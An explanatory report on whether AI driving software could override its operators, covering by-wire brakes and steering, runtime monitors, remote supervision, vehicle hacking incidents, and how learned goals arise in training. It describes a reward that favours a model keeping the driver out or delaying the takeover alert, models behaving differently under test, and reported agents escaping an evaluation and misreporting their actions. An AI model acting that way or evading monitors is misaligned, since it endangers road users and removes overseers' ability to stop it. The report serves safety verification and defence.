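# Whether an AI driving a vehicle could override its operators and cause a crash, and how its control software is verified against this

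## How software controls a vehicle and who can intervene

Vehicle control software turns commands from a driver, a pilot or another computer into movements of the brakes, steering, engine or, on an aircraft, the control surfaces of the wings and tail. In a growing number of cars, part of this software is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values. Engineers set these values by training the network on examples of driving instead of writing out rules. Nobody can read the network line by line to work out what it will do. This raises the questions of whether an AI driving a vehicle could override the people in charge and cause a crash, and how its makers can check beforehand that it will not.

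Faults in design and code have already caused software to act against its operators and crash vehicles. Whether software could also do this to pursue a goal it learned in training depends on the vehicle's design, especially which computers can control the brakes and steering and what can cut those computers off.

It is not seriously disputed that software faults can cause automated vehicles to crash. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former safety adviser to the US highway safety agency, lists four crashes of automated vehicles between 2021 and 2023 and attributes each to faulty software. Whether software could cause a crash because of goals it has learned is a harder question, and answering it requires some knowledge of how the vehicle is controlled. In this report, an operator is any person entitled to command or stop the vehicle. An override occurs when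 one party's command replaces another's at the brakes, steering or engine, and either the driver or the software can override the other.

### From the camera to the brake

Suppose a neural network is driving a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a motorway, towards stationary traffic. The car has by-wire brakes, meaning that the pedal sends an electronic signal and has no mechanical link to the brakes. The car covers 3 metres every tenth of a second. If it brakes hard, at 8 m/s² (roughly what good tyres manage on dry asphalt), it needs 3.75 seconds and 56 metres to stop.

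Cameras photograph the car's surroundings many times a second. Some cars also have radar, or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The driving model, which is the learned part of the driving software, uses these data to choose the vehicle's path or set its controls. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys such models. It lists many possible inputs, including sensor data, the car's own speed and position, maps, route commands and, in some recent systems, instructions in ordinary language. The outputs also vary. Some models output steering and throttle values, while others output a whole trajectory or a series of waypoints (positions the car should pass through).

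Older designs split the work among separate modules for recognising objects, predicting their movements, planning a path and following it. Each module has a clear job, so an engineer may be able to trace a mistake to the module that caused it. The drawback, as Guan and colleagues explain, is that information gets lost at each handover. Developers train the stages of an "end-to-end" model together to improve the final driving, though many such models keep recognisable intermediate stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that an end-to-end system has fewer parts, but that it is harder to explain why the model produced a given output, particularly when something has gone wrong.

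Usually the driving model does not work the brakes itself. It hands a trajectory to a controller, a much smaller conventional program that compares where the car is with where it should be and corrects the difference. A common type is the PID controller, which computes its correction $u$ from the error $e$ (here, the gap between the wanted and the actual speed):

$$u = K_p e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

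The first term responds to the present error, the second to accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants, called gains. *Beyond Planning* (2026) reports that retuning the gains alone can significantly improve driving performance, without changing the upstream network. It also points out that training normally stops at the planned trajectory, so the network never learns how the real brakes lag behind a command. If the motorway car's brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up force, the car travels 6 metres in that time.

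*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a research model called TCP (Trajectory-guided Control Prediction) turns its inputs into driving commands. One network processes the front camera image, while a second processes the speed, the navigation command and the goal. Their combined output feeds two branches. One predicts waypoints, which a PID controller turns into throttle, brake and steering values, and the other predicts control values directly. The final command is a weighted mixture of the two sets of values.

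In TCP, part of the brake command comes from the network with no conventional controller in between. That command is harder to check than a trajectory. A trajectory covers the next few seconds, so a simple program can test whether it runs through an occupied lane. A brake value of 0.1 doesn't show where the car will go, so the checking program must first predict the car's path.

The final steps are the same in either design. An electronic control unit at the brakes receives the requested deceleration and calculates how hard each wheel should brake. It then controls the actuators, the devices that physically brake, steer or power the car. A brake actuator might be a pump that raises fluid pressure or an electric motor that squeezes the pads against the disc.

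### Mechanical links and by-wire control

Pressing the brake pedal in a conventional car forces fluid through the brake lines to each wheel, as Jalopnik's *A Modern Production Car Is About To Debut Without A Hydraulic Braking* describes, and the fluid pushes the pads. Software can also brake such a car by running a pump. The driver can add to the software's braking but cannot cancel it by lifting a foot off the pedal.

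By-wire brakes remove the rod between the pedal and the brakes, and some also remove the hydraulic fluid. The German supplier Bosch sends the driver's request over duplicated signal lines to two independent hydraulic actuators, either of which can brake the car. Its earlier power brake still has a rod from the pedal as a backup in case of a fault. In May 2026 the brake maker Brembo confirmed that its fluid-free brakes had entered series production for an unnamed carmaker, according to Vehicle Dynamics International's *Brembo’s fluid-free Sensify system enters production for global OEM* (2026). Günnel's *Without Hydraulics Brake-by-Wire in Small Series by 2026* describes similar plans among Chinese makers. The motorway car is therefore an ordinary near-term product.

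Steering is also moving to electronic control. Mercedes-Benz's *Pioneering spirit reloaded* (2026) announced steer-by-wire for a production car, with two signal paths between the steering wheel and the steering mechanism. If both paths fail, the car can still change direction by turning its rear wheels and braking individual wheels.

These manufacturers focus on duplication, and S&P Global's *ZF develops electric brake-by-wire system for future software-defined vehicles* reports that the supplier ZF duplicates every connection and system in its brakes, as is common in aviation. Duplication protects well against a broken wire or a dead power supply, but not against a wrong command, which travels down both wires. Mechanical backups can have the same weakness. In some current brakes, valves cut the pedal off from the wheels in normal driving and open if the electricity fails, but a wrong command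 from a computer that still has power does not trigger them.

Aircraft had by-wire controls decades before cars did, but their flight-control computers do a different job from a driving model. On a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's stick sends signals to several computers, which calculate how far each control surface should move and compare results with one another. Engineers wrote the formulas these computers use, rather than producing them through training, and can read them. The pilot's commands pass through the computers even when the pilot is flying by hand, because the autopilot is a separate function that feeds commands into them. On some aircraft types, the computers also limit the pilot's commands, so that pulling the stick fully back will not stall the aircraft. Because an aircraft cannot pull over, its computers have to keep working after a failure, while a car's may only need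 to work long enough to stop the car.

### Driver assistance, automated driving and the people in charge

The same cameras and driving model can be used for either driver assistance or an automated driving system (ADS). Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human remains responsible and must supervise. An ADS performs the whole driving task while it is active. UNECE, the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for much of the world, makes the same distinction in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). Assistance supports the driver "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time", and only an ADS may let the driver disengage from driving. Apart from what the law requires of the maker, what a person can physically do depends on where that person sits.

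A driver can intervene using the pedals and the wheel. In the motorway car, though, pressing the brake pedal only sends an electronic request, and the car slows if the downstream software carries it out. The driver also has to notice that something is wrong. If noticing and reacting takes a second and a half, the car travels 45 metres before braking begins.

A safety driver is a trained employee who sits behind the wheel of an automated vehicle, ready to take over. Safety drivers use the same controls as ordinary drivers and depend just as much on the systems behind them. As of October 2026, all of Tesla's robotaxis in California carried a safety driver, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*, while Waymo's service runs with nobody in the driver's seat.

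The remaining person who can intervene is the remote supervisor, who monitors the vehicle from an operations centre over a data link. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares seven US companies and finds that remote staff generally do not steer, brake or accelerate. They provide guidance when the ADS encounters something it cannot resolve, such as an unusual road closure. None of the seven would disclose how often this happens. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that its design does not permit remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator. In the same set of letters, May Mobility wrote that its staff have no access to the by-wire controls, and Nuro wrote that its ADS is designed to override any remote input that could create a risk.

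Tesla gives its remote staff more direct control than Waymo does. According to Tesla's letter, they may drive a car themselves as a last resort if the automated driving system (ADS) grants them access, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. According to Waymo's letter, nobody had used it outside training as of February 2026.

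Remote assistance would not help the motorway car approaching a queue. Waymo (2026) gives a median one-way signal delay of about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from abroad, and the companies that gave averages reported roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. With those delays, a car at 30 m/s travels 3 to 9 metres before the signal arrives, and the remote worker still has to look, think and answer. Waymo says its remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions in real time.

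Koopman rejects the companies' description in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. This seems right about responsibility, since advice that changes a car's path can contribute to a crash. But the companies' description is less reassuring about who could stop a misbehaving ADS. If remote staff can only advise, they cannot brake a truck whose software does not follow the advice. Aurora presents the absence of remote control as protection against hackers, which it is, but it also prevents Aurora's own staff from taking control.

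A pilot sits in the vehicle, like a driver, and has more time to intervene at cruising height, but controls a fly-by-wire aircraft entirely through the computers described above. On some aircraft, software can also take control from the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system on the F-16 fighter, designed for pilots who have lost consciousness, that detects an imminent collision with the ground, takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. A software override can therefore be intended, and a vehicle whose software could never override a human would lack this protection.

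### Faults, specifications and monitors

Engineers who work on this give "fault" and "failure" stricter meanings than the words have in everyday speech. A fault is a defect in part of the system, and a failure is when the system does not do what it should. If a programmer typed a plus instead of a minus in the code that computes the distance to the vehicle ahead, the motorway car has a fault from the day it leaves the factory. The failure occurs when that line runs and the car does not brake, possibly years later.

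Faults are either random or systematic. A solder joint that cracks on one car is a random fault. Engineers can't predict when it will happen, but they can estimate the rate, and a second copy of the part helps because two joints seldom crack at once. The mistyped minus sign is a systematic fault. Every car with that software has it, and a backup computer running the same code will make the same error at the same moment. Faults that come from training are also systematic. If the training data contained no overturned lorries, every copy of the network has that gap, and if training had produced an unwanted goal, every copy would have that goal.

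To call anything a failure one needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Writing one is harder than it looks. "Do not hit the vehicle ahead" seems a fair start: the distance $d$ must stay above zero. Hobbs and colleagues show the trouble with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it meets the requirement, and nothing can save it. A usable specification has to keep the car in states from which it can still stop. For an obstacle that is standing still, with speed $v$, available deceleration $a$ and a delay $\tau$ before the brakes bite, that means

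$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With $\tau = 0.2$ s and $a = 8$ m/s², the motorway car needs 62 metres to stop. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it needs almost 119 metres, so a rule that works on a dry road can be insufficient after rain.

Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification describes the right system. For the motorway car, verification would show that it brakes every time the distance to an object ahead falls to 62 metres. Validation might then show that a car that passes verification is still unsafe, because "an object" includes a drifting plastic bag, and stopping suddenly for one risks a collision from behind.

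A monitor is a separate, simpler component that checks the driving model's commands or the state of the vehicle and can take control away. If the network commands the car to accelerate towards the queue, the monitor compares the distance with the formula above. Before the margin is gone, it passes control of the brakes to a backup controller, a trusted program that in this case only slows the car in its lane. Hobbs and colleagues stress that such a mechanism does not depend on what it supervises, which may be a neural network or a human pilot. The monitor does not have to identify why the command was wrong, whether the cause was a typing error, a gap in the training data or a learned goal. It must sit between the driving model and the actuators, and the model's commands must have no other route to the brakes.

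## Deciding what to guard against: defects, tampering and learned goals

Driving software can act against the people in charge of a vehicle because it has a defect, because someone tampered with it, or because training gave it a goal that nobody intended. Engineers have to decide which of these to guard against, though the evidence for them is uneven. A software defect preceded a filmed highway crash in 2026, and researchers have remotely taken over functions of a real car. The argument for learned goals is based on how training works and on the behaviour of software agents unrelated to vehicles.

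### A defect: the Lynk & Co headlights

On the night of 25 February 2026, a Z20, a compact electric SUV from the Chinese carmaker Geely's Lynk & Co brand, was on a highway when someone in the car asked the voice assistant to turn off the reading light. The headlights went out too. According to the owner's account in Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026), attempts to switch them back on failed and the car hit a guardrail. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* reports that the assistant replied that it could not complete the operation. At 30 m/s, a car travels 90 metres without headlights in the three seconds it might take to speak a command and hear the refusal.

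Within a day, Mu Jun, deputy general manager of the company's sales arm, confirmed that a voice command had switched off the headlights of a moving Z20, according to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving*. He apologised and announced a software update that would be sent to the cars wirelessly. Since the update, only a manual control can turn the headlights off while the car is moving.

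Other parts of the story are less certain. Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, cites a dashcam video in which the occupants seem to talk normally after the crash, and Internet Info Agency (2026) mentions no reports of injuries. The report that attempts to restore the lights failed comes from the owner, and InsideEVs treats the link between the lights and the crash as alleged. Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) reports that a passenger gave the command, while other accounts say the driver did. It also repeats, without confirming them, owners' claims that they had noticed the flaw long before and that holding the high-beam lever forces the lights back on. The claim that Lynk & Co never formally recalled the cars is weakly supported, because it appears in an AI-generated summary attached to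 Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026).

This probably happened because the assistant mistook a request about the reading lamps for one about all the lights. Owners of other cars soon tried similar commands. In their tests, summarised by Internet Info Agency (2026), Zeekr models and the Deepal S05 obeyed "turn off all lights" while moving. Teslas told the driver to park first, and Xiaomi's cars had to be in Park. Ismail reports that cars mostly refused commands that named the headlights, but some models obeyed vaguer ones.

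That pattern suggests that some makers had been checking the wording of commands. Such a check has to anticipate every phrase that could turn off the headlights. A check at the lamp needs only the car's speed and perhaps the time of day. Gasgoo describes one that rejects the command if the car is moving fast at night. Lynk & Co's repair is simpler still, and prevents the assistant from turning off the headlights of a moving car even if it misunderstands a command.

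The incident came from a systematic fault that the right phrase would trigger. Zhang Xiang, an engineering association official, told Global Times that the incident was better understood as a stage in the development of intelligent cars than as a failure of product quality, but that is too generous. The crash is evidence of missing checks, and it provides little evidence about how driving models behave, because the voice assistant is not a driving model and had no part in steering or braking.

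### Tampering: the Jeep and the Oslo buses

In July 2015, two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, showed that they could control parts of a Jeep Cherokee remotely through its radio, which had a mobile connection. According to a public notice from CERT Coordination Center, *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), they could disable the transmission and, at lower speeds, shut off the engine and apply or disable the brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. The Jeep had no driving model, but its radio had a route to the networks that carried commands to the rest of the car, so whoever controlled the radio could send some of those commands.

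The US highway safety agency, NHTSA, received the researchers' report on 20 July. The mobile provider closed the open connection on 22 July, and Fiat Chrysler filed a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles the next day, according to NHTSA's *Software security vulnerability* (2015). The company maintained that it had not determined that the weakness was a safety defect. NHTSA disagreed, and its recall letter, *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities* (2015), stated that exploiting the weakness could increase the risk of a crash.

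Owners could install the repair from a USB drive or visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that about 80% of the vehicles had been repaired after one year and 98.6% after two. In the meantime, the closed mobile connection protected unrepaired vehicles from long-range attack, but not from every other means of access.

*Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, a copy of the agency's later summary, lists 30 complaints or field reports in which owners alleged or suspected hacking. Owners submitted 26 of these after a magazine had described the research, and the investigators confirmed no case of hacking. It would be a mistake to treat the lack of confirmed cases as a low failure rate, because a failure rate describes random faults. An attacker chooses when to act, and one working method may affect every vehicle with the same radio.

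The Oslo buses raise a different problem because the manufacturer has outside access for an ordinary purpose. In August 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, tested two electric buses in a disused mine, where the rock blocked external signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* compares a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong with a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. Only the Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates, and Yutong could reach the control system for its battery and power supply through the mobile network. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable.

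Some of the coverage dropped the qualifier "in theory". Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) opens by reporting that the maker could turn the buses off, but EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* notes that Ruter reported no actual shutdown. Yutong says remote intervention is technically impossible. The Danish transport company Movia told Associated Press that advisers involved in the research had found that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. This need not contradict Ruter if "control" means driving the bus, which Ruter agrees nobody can do remotely. But cutting the power would still override the driver and could leave the bus stopped on a level crossing.

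Later work has not settled the matter. In September 2026, Movia published an assessment in which the consultancy EY found no documented reason to single out Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk. EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses, so its findings cannot show what a maker's connection to its buses makes possible. Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reports in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that Movia nevertheless plans to tighten its security.

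Sources also disagree about how easily an operator can block remote access. Ruter says the bus's critical functions have a single connection, which makes them easy to isolate, and plans to delay incoming updates so that it can examine them. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), the latter a member of the test project, are much less confident in *ITS Norway mener*. They write that the 2025 test never demonstrated removing the SIM card, and that signals can also arrive by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, or through an embedded SIM that is hard to find. The maker also encrypts its updates, and if Ruter cannot read an update, delaying it provides more time but perhaps little insight into its contents.

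Operators also cannot simply do without the connection, because it lets them fix software quickly. Lynk & Co repaired its cars within about a day through an over-the-air update, while a fifth of the recalled Fiat Chrysler vehicles still lacked their software fix after a year.

### How training can produce an aim nobody wrote

To train a driving model, engineers choose a score, and a program adjusts the network's values until the score is good. In imitation learning, the score measures how closely the network copies human drivers. Take $N$ recorded moments, where $x_i$ stands for the camera images and other inputs at one moment and $a_i$ for what the human driver did. Training looks for the values $\theta$ that make the average squared error small:

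$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert f_\theta(x_i) - a_i \right\rVert^2$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for the same inputs. Very different rules can produce the same low $L$. Suppose that whenever the recorded drivers slowed for traffic, the vehicle ahead was showing its brake lights. "Slow down when the gap shrinks" and "slow down when red lights come on ahead" then fit the recordings equally well, so minimising $L$ does not favour the rule the engineers intended. A vehicle that had learned only the brake-light rule would not slow down behind a lorry with broken brake lights.

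That is still close to an ordinary defect. Reinforcement learning, in which the model drives (usually in simulation) and a program rewards the results, can produce something more like a goal. An invented reward might give one point for every 100 metres and subtract 50 for each handover to the human driver and 10,000 for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip with two awkward junctions, a model that hands over at both scores $100 - 2 \times 50 = 0$. A model that never hands over, and crashes on one such trip in a thousand, averages about $100 - 10 = 90$. Training on this reward favours the model that keeps the driver out, even though nobody wrote an instruction to do so. If the model could also delay the chime that alerts the driver, and the delay prevented takeovers that carried the same penalty, delaying it would raise the model's score.

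"Goal" here means a tendency to bring about one result across many situations, including ones where somebody tries to prevent it. It doesn't imply consciousness or malice. The distinction between a learned goal and a gap in the training data matters to safety engineers because errors caused by a gap have no particular tendency to occur where a vehicle's protections are weak. But if those protections block a rewarded result during training, the training is in effect a search for ways around them. Tests may not reveal that the software has learned one, particularly if it behaves differently when it detects a test.

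Some software agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks with computer tools, exceeded their authority in 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and got into outside systems while trying to complete their assignment. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests tended to go beyond its authorised tasks and sometimes misreported its actions.

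These agents worked on computer networks, and none drove a vehicle. There are good reasons to doubt that the evidence applies to driving models. An agent can run programs, contact outside services and pursue one task through many steps, whereas a typical driving model outputs a path for the next few seconds, then another. It has no tools and writes no reports that could be false. If it is trained to copy human drivers, the training does little to reward getting around a restriction. Developers also commonly fix the network's weights before installing it in a car, so it does not keep learning on the road.

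On the other hand, the trouble may come from training a model towards a score, and driving models are trained that way too. Digital Trends reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing tasks but worse at staying within limits, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems finds it difficult to balance the two. Developers of driving models face a similar trade-off, since a robotaxi that stops at every doubt is of no use to its passengers. The tasks given to driving models are also getting broader, and some recent models already accept instructions in ordinary language.

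The agent incidents are weak evidence that today's driving models have goals of their own, but better evidence that a developer's intentions do not rule such goals out. A driving model's narrow output limits elaborate scheming far more than it limits damage. At 30 m/s, a steering command that produces a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², well within the grip of tyres on a dry road, moves a car 1.8 metres sideways in 1.1 seconds. That is enough to take it from the centre of a 3.6-metre lane to straddling the line. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to notice and react would be too late to prevent this, whatever produced the command.

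### Designing for any command at all

Engineers can protect a vehicle without settling that argument. Under the arbitrary-output assumption, they design as if the driving model could issue any command at any moment, for any reason.

A state of the car is recoverable if the backup controller can stop the car from there without hitting anything. Suppose the car begins in a recoverable state and the monitor runs ten times a second. At each check, the monitor lets the driving model keep control only if the car will still be recoverable a tenth of a second later, even after the worst command the model could give. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. Either way, the car is recoverable at the second check, and by the same reasoning at every later check until the end of the drive, whatever the reason for the model's commands.

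The assumption has a price, and it is possible to calculate it. On a dry road, the motorway car needed 62 metres to stop. Now let the driving model command full acceleration, say 4 m/s², just after a check. By the next check, the car has travelled 3.02 metres and reached 30.4 m/s. If the monitor then cuts the motor's power at once and the car brakes as before, the total distance is

$$3.02 + 30.4 \times 0.2 + \frac{30.4^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 67 \text{ metres}.$$

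So the monitor has to step in at 67 metres. The extra five metres allow for anything the driving model might do during that tenth of a second.

The same check therefore covers defects, learned goals and tampering with the network, such as a hidden trigger that an attacker planted. Engineers also no longer need to know how likely an attack or a learned goal is, which they couldn't reliably estimate from the Jeep complaints and the agent incidents. Lynk & Co's repair follows the same logic on a small scale, so nobody has to trust the voice assistant.

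A car that always kept a safe distance but ignored an operator's request to pull over would pass every check above, because those checks only cover collision avoidance. For the operator to be able to stop the car even when the driving model misbehaves, the request has to reach the backup controller without passing through the model.

### Testing the condition

The argument holds only while the driving model cannot alter the monitor, its inputs or the actuators. Each part of that condition can fail, sometimes without any hacking.

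A neural network turns numbers into other numbers and cannot by itself rewrite another program, but the software around it might. If the driving software and the monitor share a computer, a memory error in one can corrupt the data of the other, and a driving program that takes too much processor time can delay the monitor's check. At motorway speed, the vehicle travels another 3 metres for each missed check. Updates create a larger vulnerability. If one channel can replace both the driving model and the monitor, whoever controls that channel can tamper with the model and also remove the monitor that guards against it. The arbitrary-output assumption therefore covers tampering only if the attacker can alter the driving model but not the monitor.

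The monitor's inputs are perhaps the easiest part to get wrong. If the monitor takes its list of obstacles from the driving model, it will miss any lorry the model misses, and the distance formula will treat the road as clear. Separate sensors remove this dependence, but the driving model still affects what they can detect because it controls where the car goes. It can drive the car into fog, or so close behind a lorry that the sensors can't detect the road ahead. The monitor then has to treat the space it can't observe as possibly occupied. With the figures used above, a clear view of only 40 metres means limiting the car to about 81 km/h.

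Commands can also reach the actuators without passing through the driving model. In the Jeep, they arrived from the radio, so even a perfect monitor between a driving model and the brakes would not have stopped them. The CERT Coordination Center advised manufacturers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment, diagnostic and remote communication systems, or to limit access between them carefully. Newer vehicles may have less of this separation. Ruter expects the next generation of buses to have more integrated systems that are harder to secure, and Breivik and Tjomsland warn that driver assistance adds a layer of software between driver and vehicle that only the maker controls.

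A driving model can also weaken the actuators through commands that each look harmless. Light braking all the way down a mountain road heats the brakes. If the heat halves their deceleration, the car needs nearly twice the distance to stop, and a monitor that still uses the old deceleration figure will step in much too late. The definition of a recoverable state therefore has to include the condition of the brakes and the power supply. Electric brakes and the computers that command them need electricity, and the Yutong test concerned remote access to a vehicle's power supply.

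Whether a car meets the condition depends on its wiring and software. To check, an engineer has to trace every path to the brakes, steering or motor back to its source, including paths that exist only for the radio, servicing or software updates.

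## Tracing who has the last word over brakes, steering and power

An authority map records everything that can command each actuator, which command prevails when two conflict, and which component selects it. It also shows whether the operator's command travels through hardware or software that the driving model could affect. Engineers need the map before they design a monitor, because a monitor can only check commands that pass through it. The map also helps test a maker's claim that the driver can always take over, which may be true of the brakes but not the steering.

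### Drawing the map

The engineer starts at the actuator and traces control backwards. For the motorway car's brake pump, the engineer identifies the pipes and wires that reach it, then everything that can put a signal on each wire, and continues until every route ends at a person, a sensor or a program. A wiring diagram isn't enough, because many computers in a car share the same pair of wires. On the most common type of car network, a brake unit recognises a message by its label and has no built-in way to check which computer sent it. The engineer therefore needs a list of the labels the brake unit accepts and a list of every computer that could send them, including any that were never meant to send brake commands but could, like the Jeep's radio.

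The next step is to find the rule for each conflict. A simple rule for brakes is to obey whichever source requests the most deceleration:

$$b = \max(b_{\text{driver}},\ b_{\text{model}},\ b_{\text{emergency}})$$

Here $b_{\text{emergency}}$ comes from automatic emergency braking, a separate function that brakes when a collision is imminent. If the driver requests 8 m/s² and the driving model requests nothing, the car brakes at 8 m/s². It does the same if the model requests 8 m/s² on an empty road and the driver requests nothing. The driver can therefore override the model when it brakes too little, but not when it brakes too much. Braking too much can also cause a crash, because a following driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react, and then brakes equally hard, must be at least 45 metres behind at 30 m/s. The map therefore needs separate entries for too little and too much braking.

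Then the engineer finds the component that applies the rule. It may be a rod or other mechanical part, the brake unit's firmware (its stored program), or the computer that runs the driving model. That computer is the worst place for the rule, because one fault there could corrupt both the model's command and the rule that is supposed to limit it.

Finally, the engineer checks whether the route that carries the operator's commands shares a processor, memory, power supply, network or update channel with the driving model. On many car networks, messages labelled high-priority go first. A driving computer that sent such messages constantly could delay the brake pedal's messages, so the brake unit would not respond to the pedal in time even if it were programmed to give the pedal priority.

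To test whether a person can overrule the driving computer, testers can make the computer send the most harmful commands it can, and as many as it can, while somebody presses the pedal and turns the wheel. This is more useful than pulling the computer's fuse and pressing the pedal, which only shows what happens when the computer has no power.

### The motorway car with a hydraulic link

Suppose the motorway car has conventional hydraulic brakes, and the driver brakes while the network is accelerating the car towards the stationary queue. The driver's foot creates hydraulic pressure that no message from the driving computer can directly cancel.

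The anti-lock system is an important exception, because it is designed to override the driver and can do so even in a car with a full hydraulic link. It stops the wheels from skidding by closing valves between the pedal and a wheel and releasing some of the pressure. The engineer therefore has to find out whether the driving computer can command those valves. If the computer can only request more deceleration, it cannot reduce the driver's braking. If the network that carries those requests also accepts a servicing command that opens the valves, the driver's braking depends on whatever prevents that command from working on the road.

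A mechanical link between the pedal and the brakes can also be weak. If the power assistance fails and the driver's leg alone produces a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs $30^2 / (2 \times 2.5) = 180$ metres to stop, compared with 56 at full braking. The driver still has final control over the brakes, but the car may hit a queue of traffic before it can stop.

Power needs its own entry on the map of what controls the car, because the accelerator in a modern car is usually electronic even when the brakes are hydraulic. If the driving computer keeps requesting 4 m/s² of acceleration while the driver brakes, the motor works against the brakes. In the simple case where the brakes can supply only enough force to slow the car at 8 m/s², it slows at 4 m/s² instead and needs about 113 metres to stop from 30 m/s. Many cars avoid this with firmware that cuts the motor when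 the driver presses the brake. The map should also include that firmware and the computer it runs on.

In this car, a shaft called the steering column connects the steering wheel to the front wheels. An electric motor assists the driver, and the driving computer steers through the same motor. To steer against the computer, the driver has to overpower the motor. Whether an ordinary person can do so depends on the maximum torque (twisting force) that the motor's firmware allows, and on whether the driving computer can raise that limit.

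### The same car fully by wire

If electronic signals replace the brake fluid and the steering column, the driver's strength no longer matters, because the driver's foot and hands only move sensors. A program then decides every conflict between the driver and the AI.

There are two basic ways to wire the brake pedal. In the first, its sensor sends signals straight to the brake unit, over wires that the driving computer doesn't use. The brake unit compares the pedal's request with the model's, and the driver keeps the last word as long as the unit's firmware works. In the second, the pedal's signal goes to a central computer, which combines it with the model's request and sends a single braking request to the brakes. If this is also the driving computer, the driver's command has to pass through the machine the driver is trying to overrule. If it freezes for half a second at 108 km/h, the car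 travels 15 metres before the brake unit receives the driver's command.

The two cars feel identical from the driver's seat. Both brake when the driver presses the pedal, and either can have duplicated wires and pumps, so the difference is visible only on the map.

| Actuator | What can command it | Result when driver and driving model conflict | Component that decides | Could the driving computer affect the driver's route? |
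|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes, hydraulic | Pedal, driving computer, emergency braking, anti-lock unit | Driver can add braking but not cancel it | Fluid and valves | Only if it can command the valves |
| Brakes, by wire, pedal wired to brake unit | The same | Larger request prevails | Brake unit's firmware | Only through a shared power supply or update channel |
| Brakes, by wire, pedal wired to driving computer | The same | Whatever the driving computer sends | Driving computer | Yes |
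| Steering with a column | Steering wheel, driving computer | Driver prevails if the motor's torque is low enough | Torque limit, then muscle | Only if it can raise the limit |
| Steering by wire | Steering-wheel sensor, driving computer | Depends on the programmed threshold | Steering unit's firmware | Depends on the wiring, as with the brakes |
| Motor, either car | Accelerator, driving computer, speed limiter, brake unit | Depends on the program | Motor controller's firmware | Depends on the wiring, as with the brakes |

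The button that switches the driving software off needs a separate entry in the trace, because on some designs it may only send a message that the software must act on. A switch that disconnects the driving computer's commands from the actuators doesn't depend on the software responding, but something else must then be ready to steer and brake.

### What the law requires of driver assistance

UNECE's Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, gives the driver priority over the system in most conflicts. Paragraph 2.29 defines driver override as any temporary intervention by the driver through the braking, transmission, accelerator or steering controls. Under paragraph 5.1.4, the driver must be able to override or deactivate the system safely at any time. After the driver switches it off, no other system may start automatically to keep the car moving.

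If the driver brakes harder than the system, the system loses control of the speed and may not resume until the driver takes a separate action. If the driver uses the accelerator to request more acceleration than the system, the driver also prevails, but the system takes back speed control by itself afterwards. The driver can therefore use the accelerator to cancel braking that the system should not have started, which the simple braking rule above does not allow.

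The force a driver needs to override the steering must not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is a torque of 9.5 newton-metres. In a car with a steering column, the limit restricts how hard the motor may resist the driver, while in a steer-by-wire car it is a software threshold that determines when a turn of the wheel counts as an override.

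A driver who is allowed to intervene also needs time to do so. Regulation 171 addresses this through controllability, which paragraph 2.28 defines as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided when a hazardous condition occurs. Paragraph 5.3.6 requires the system's actions, including those that result from a failure, to remain controllable for the driver, allowing for reaction time. One method it lists is limiting the system's steering output.

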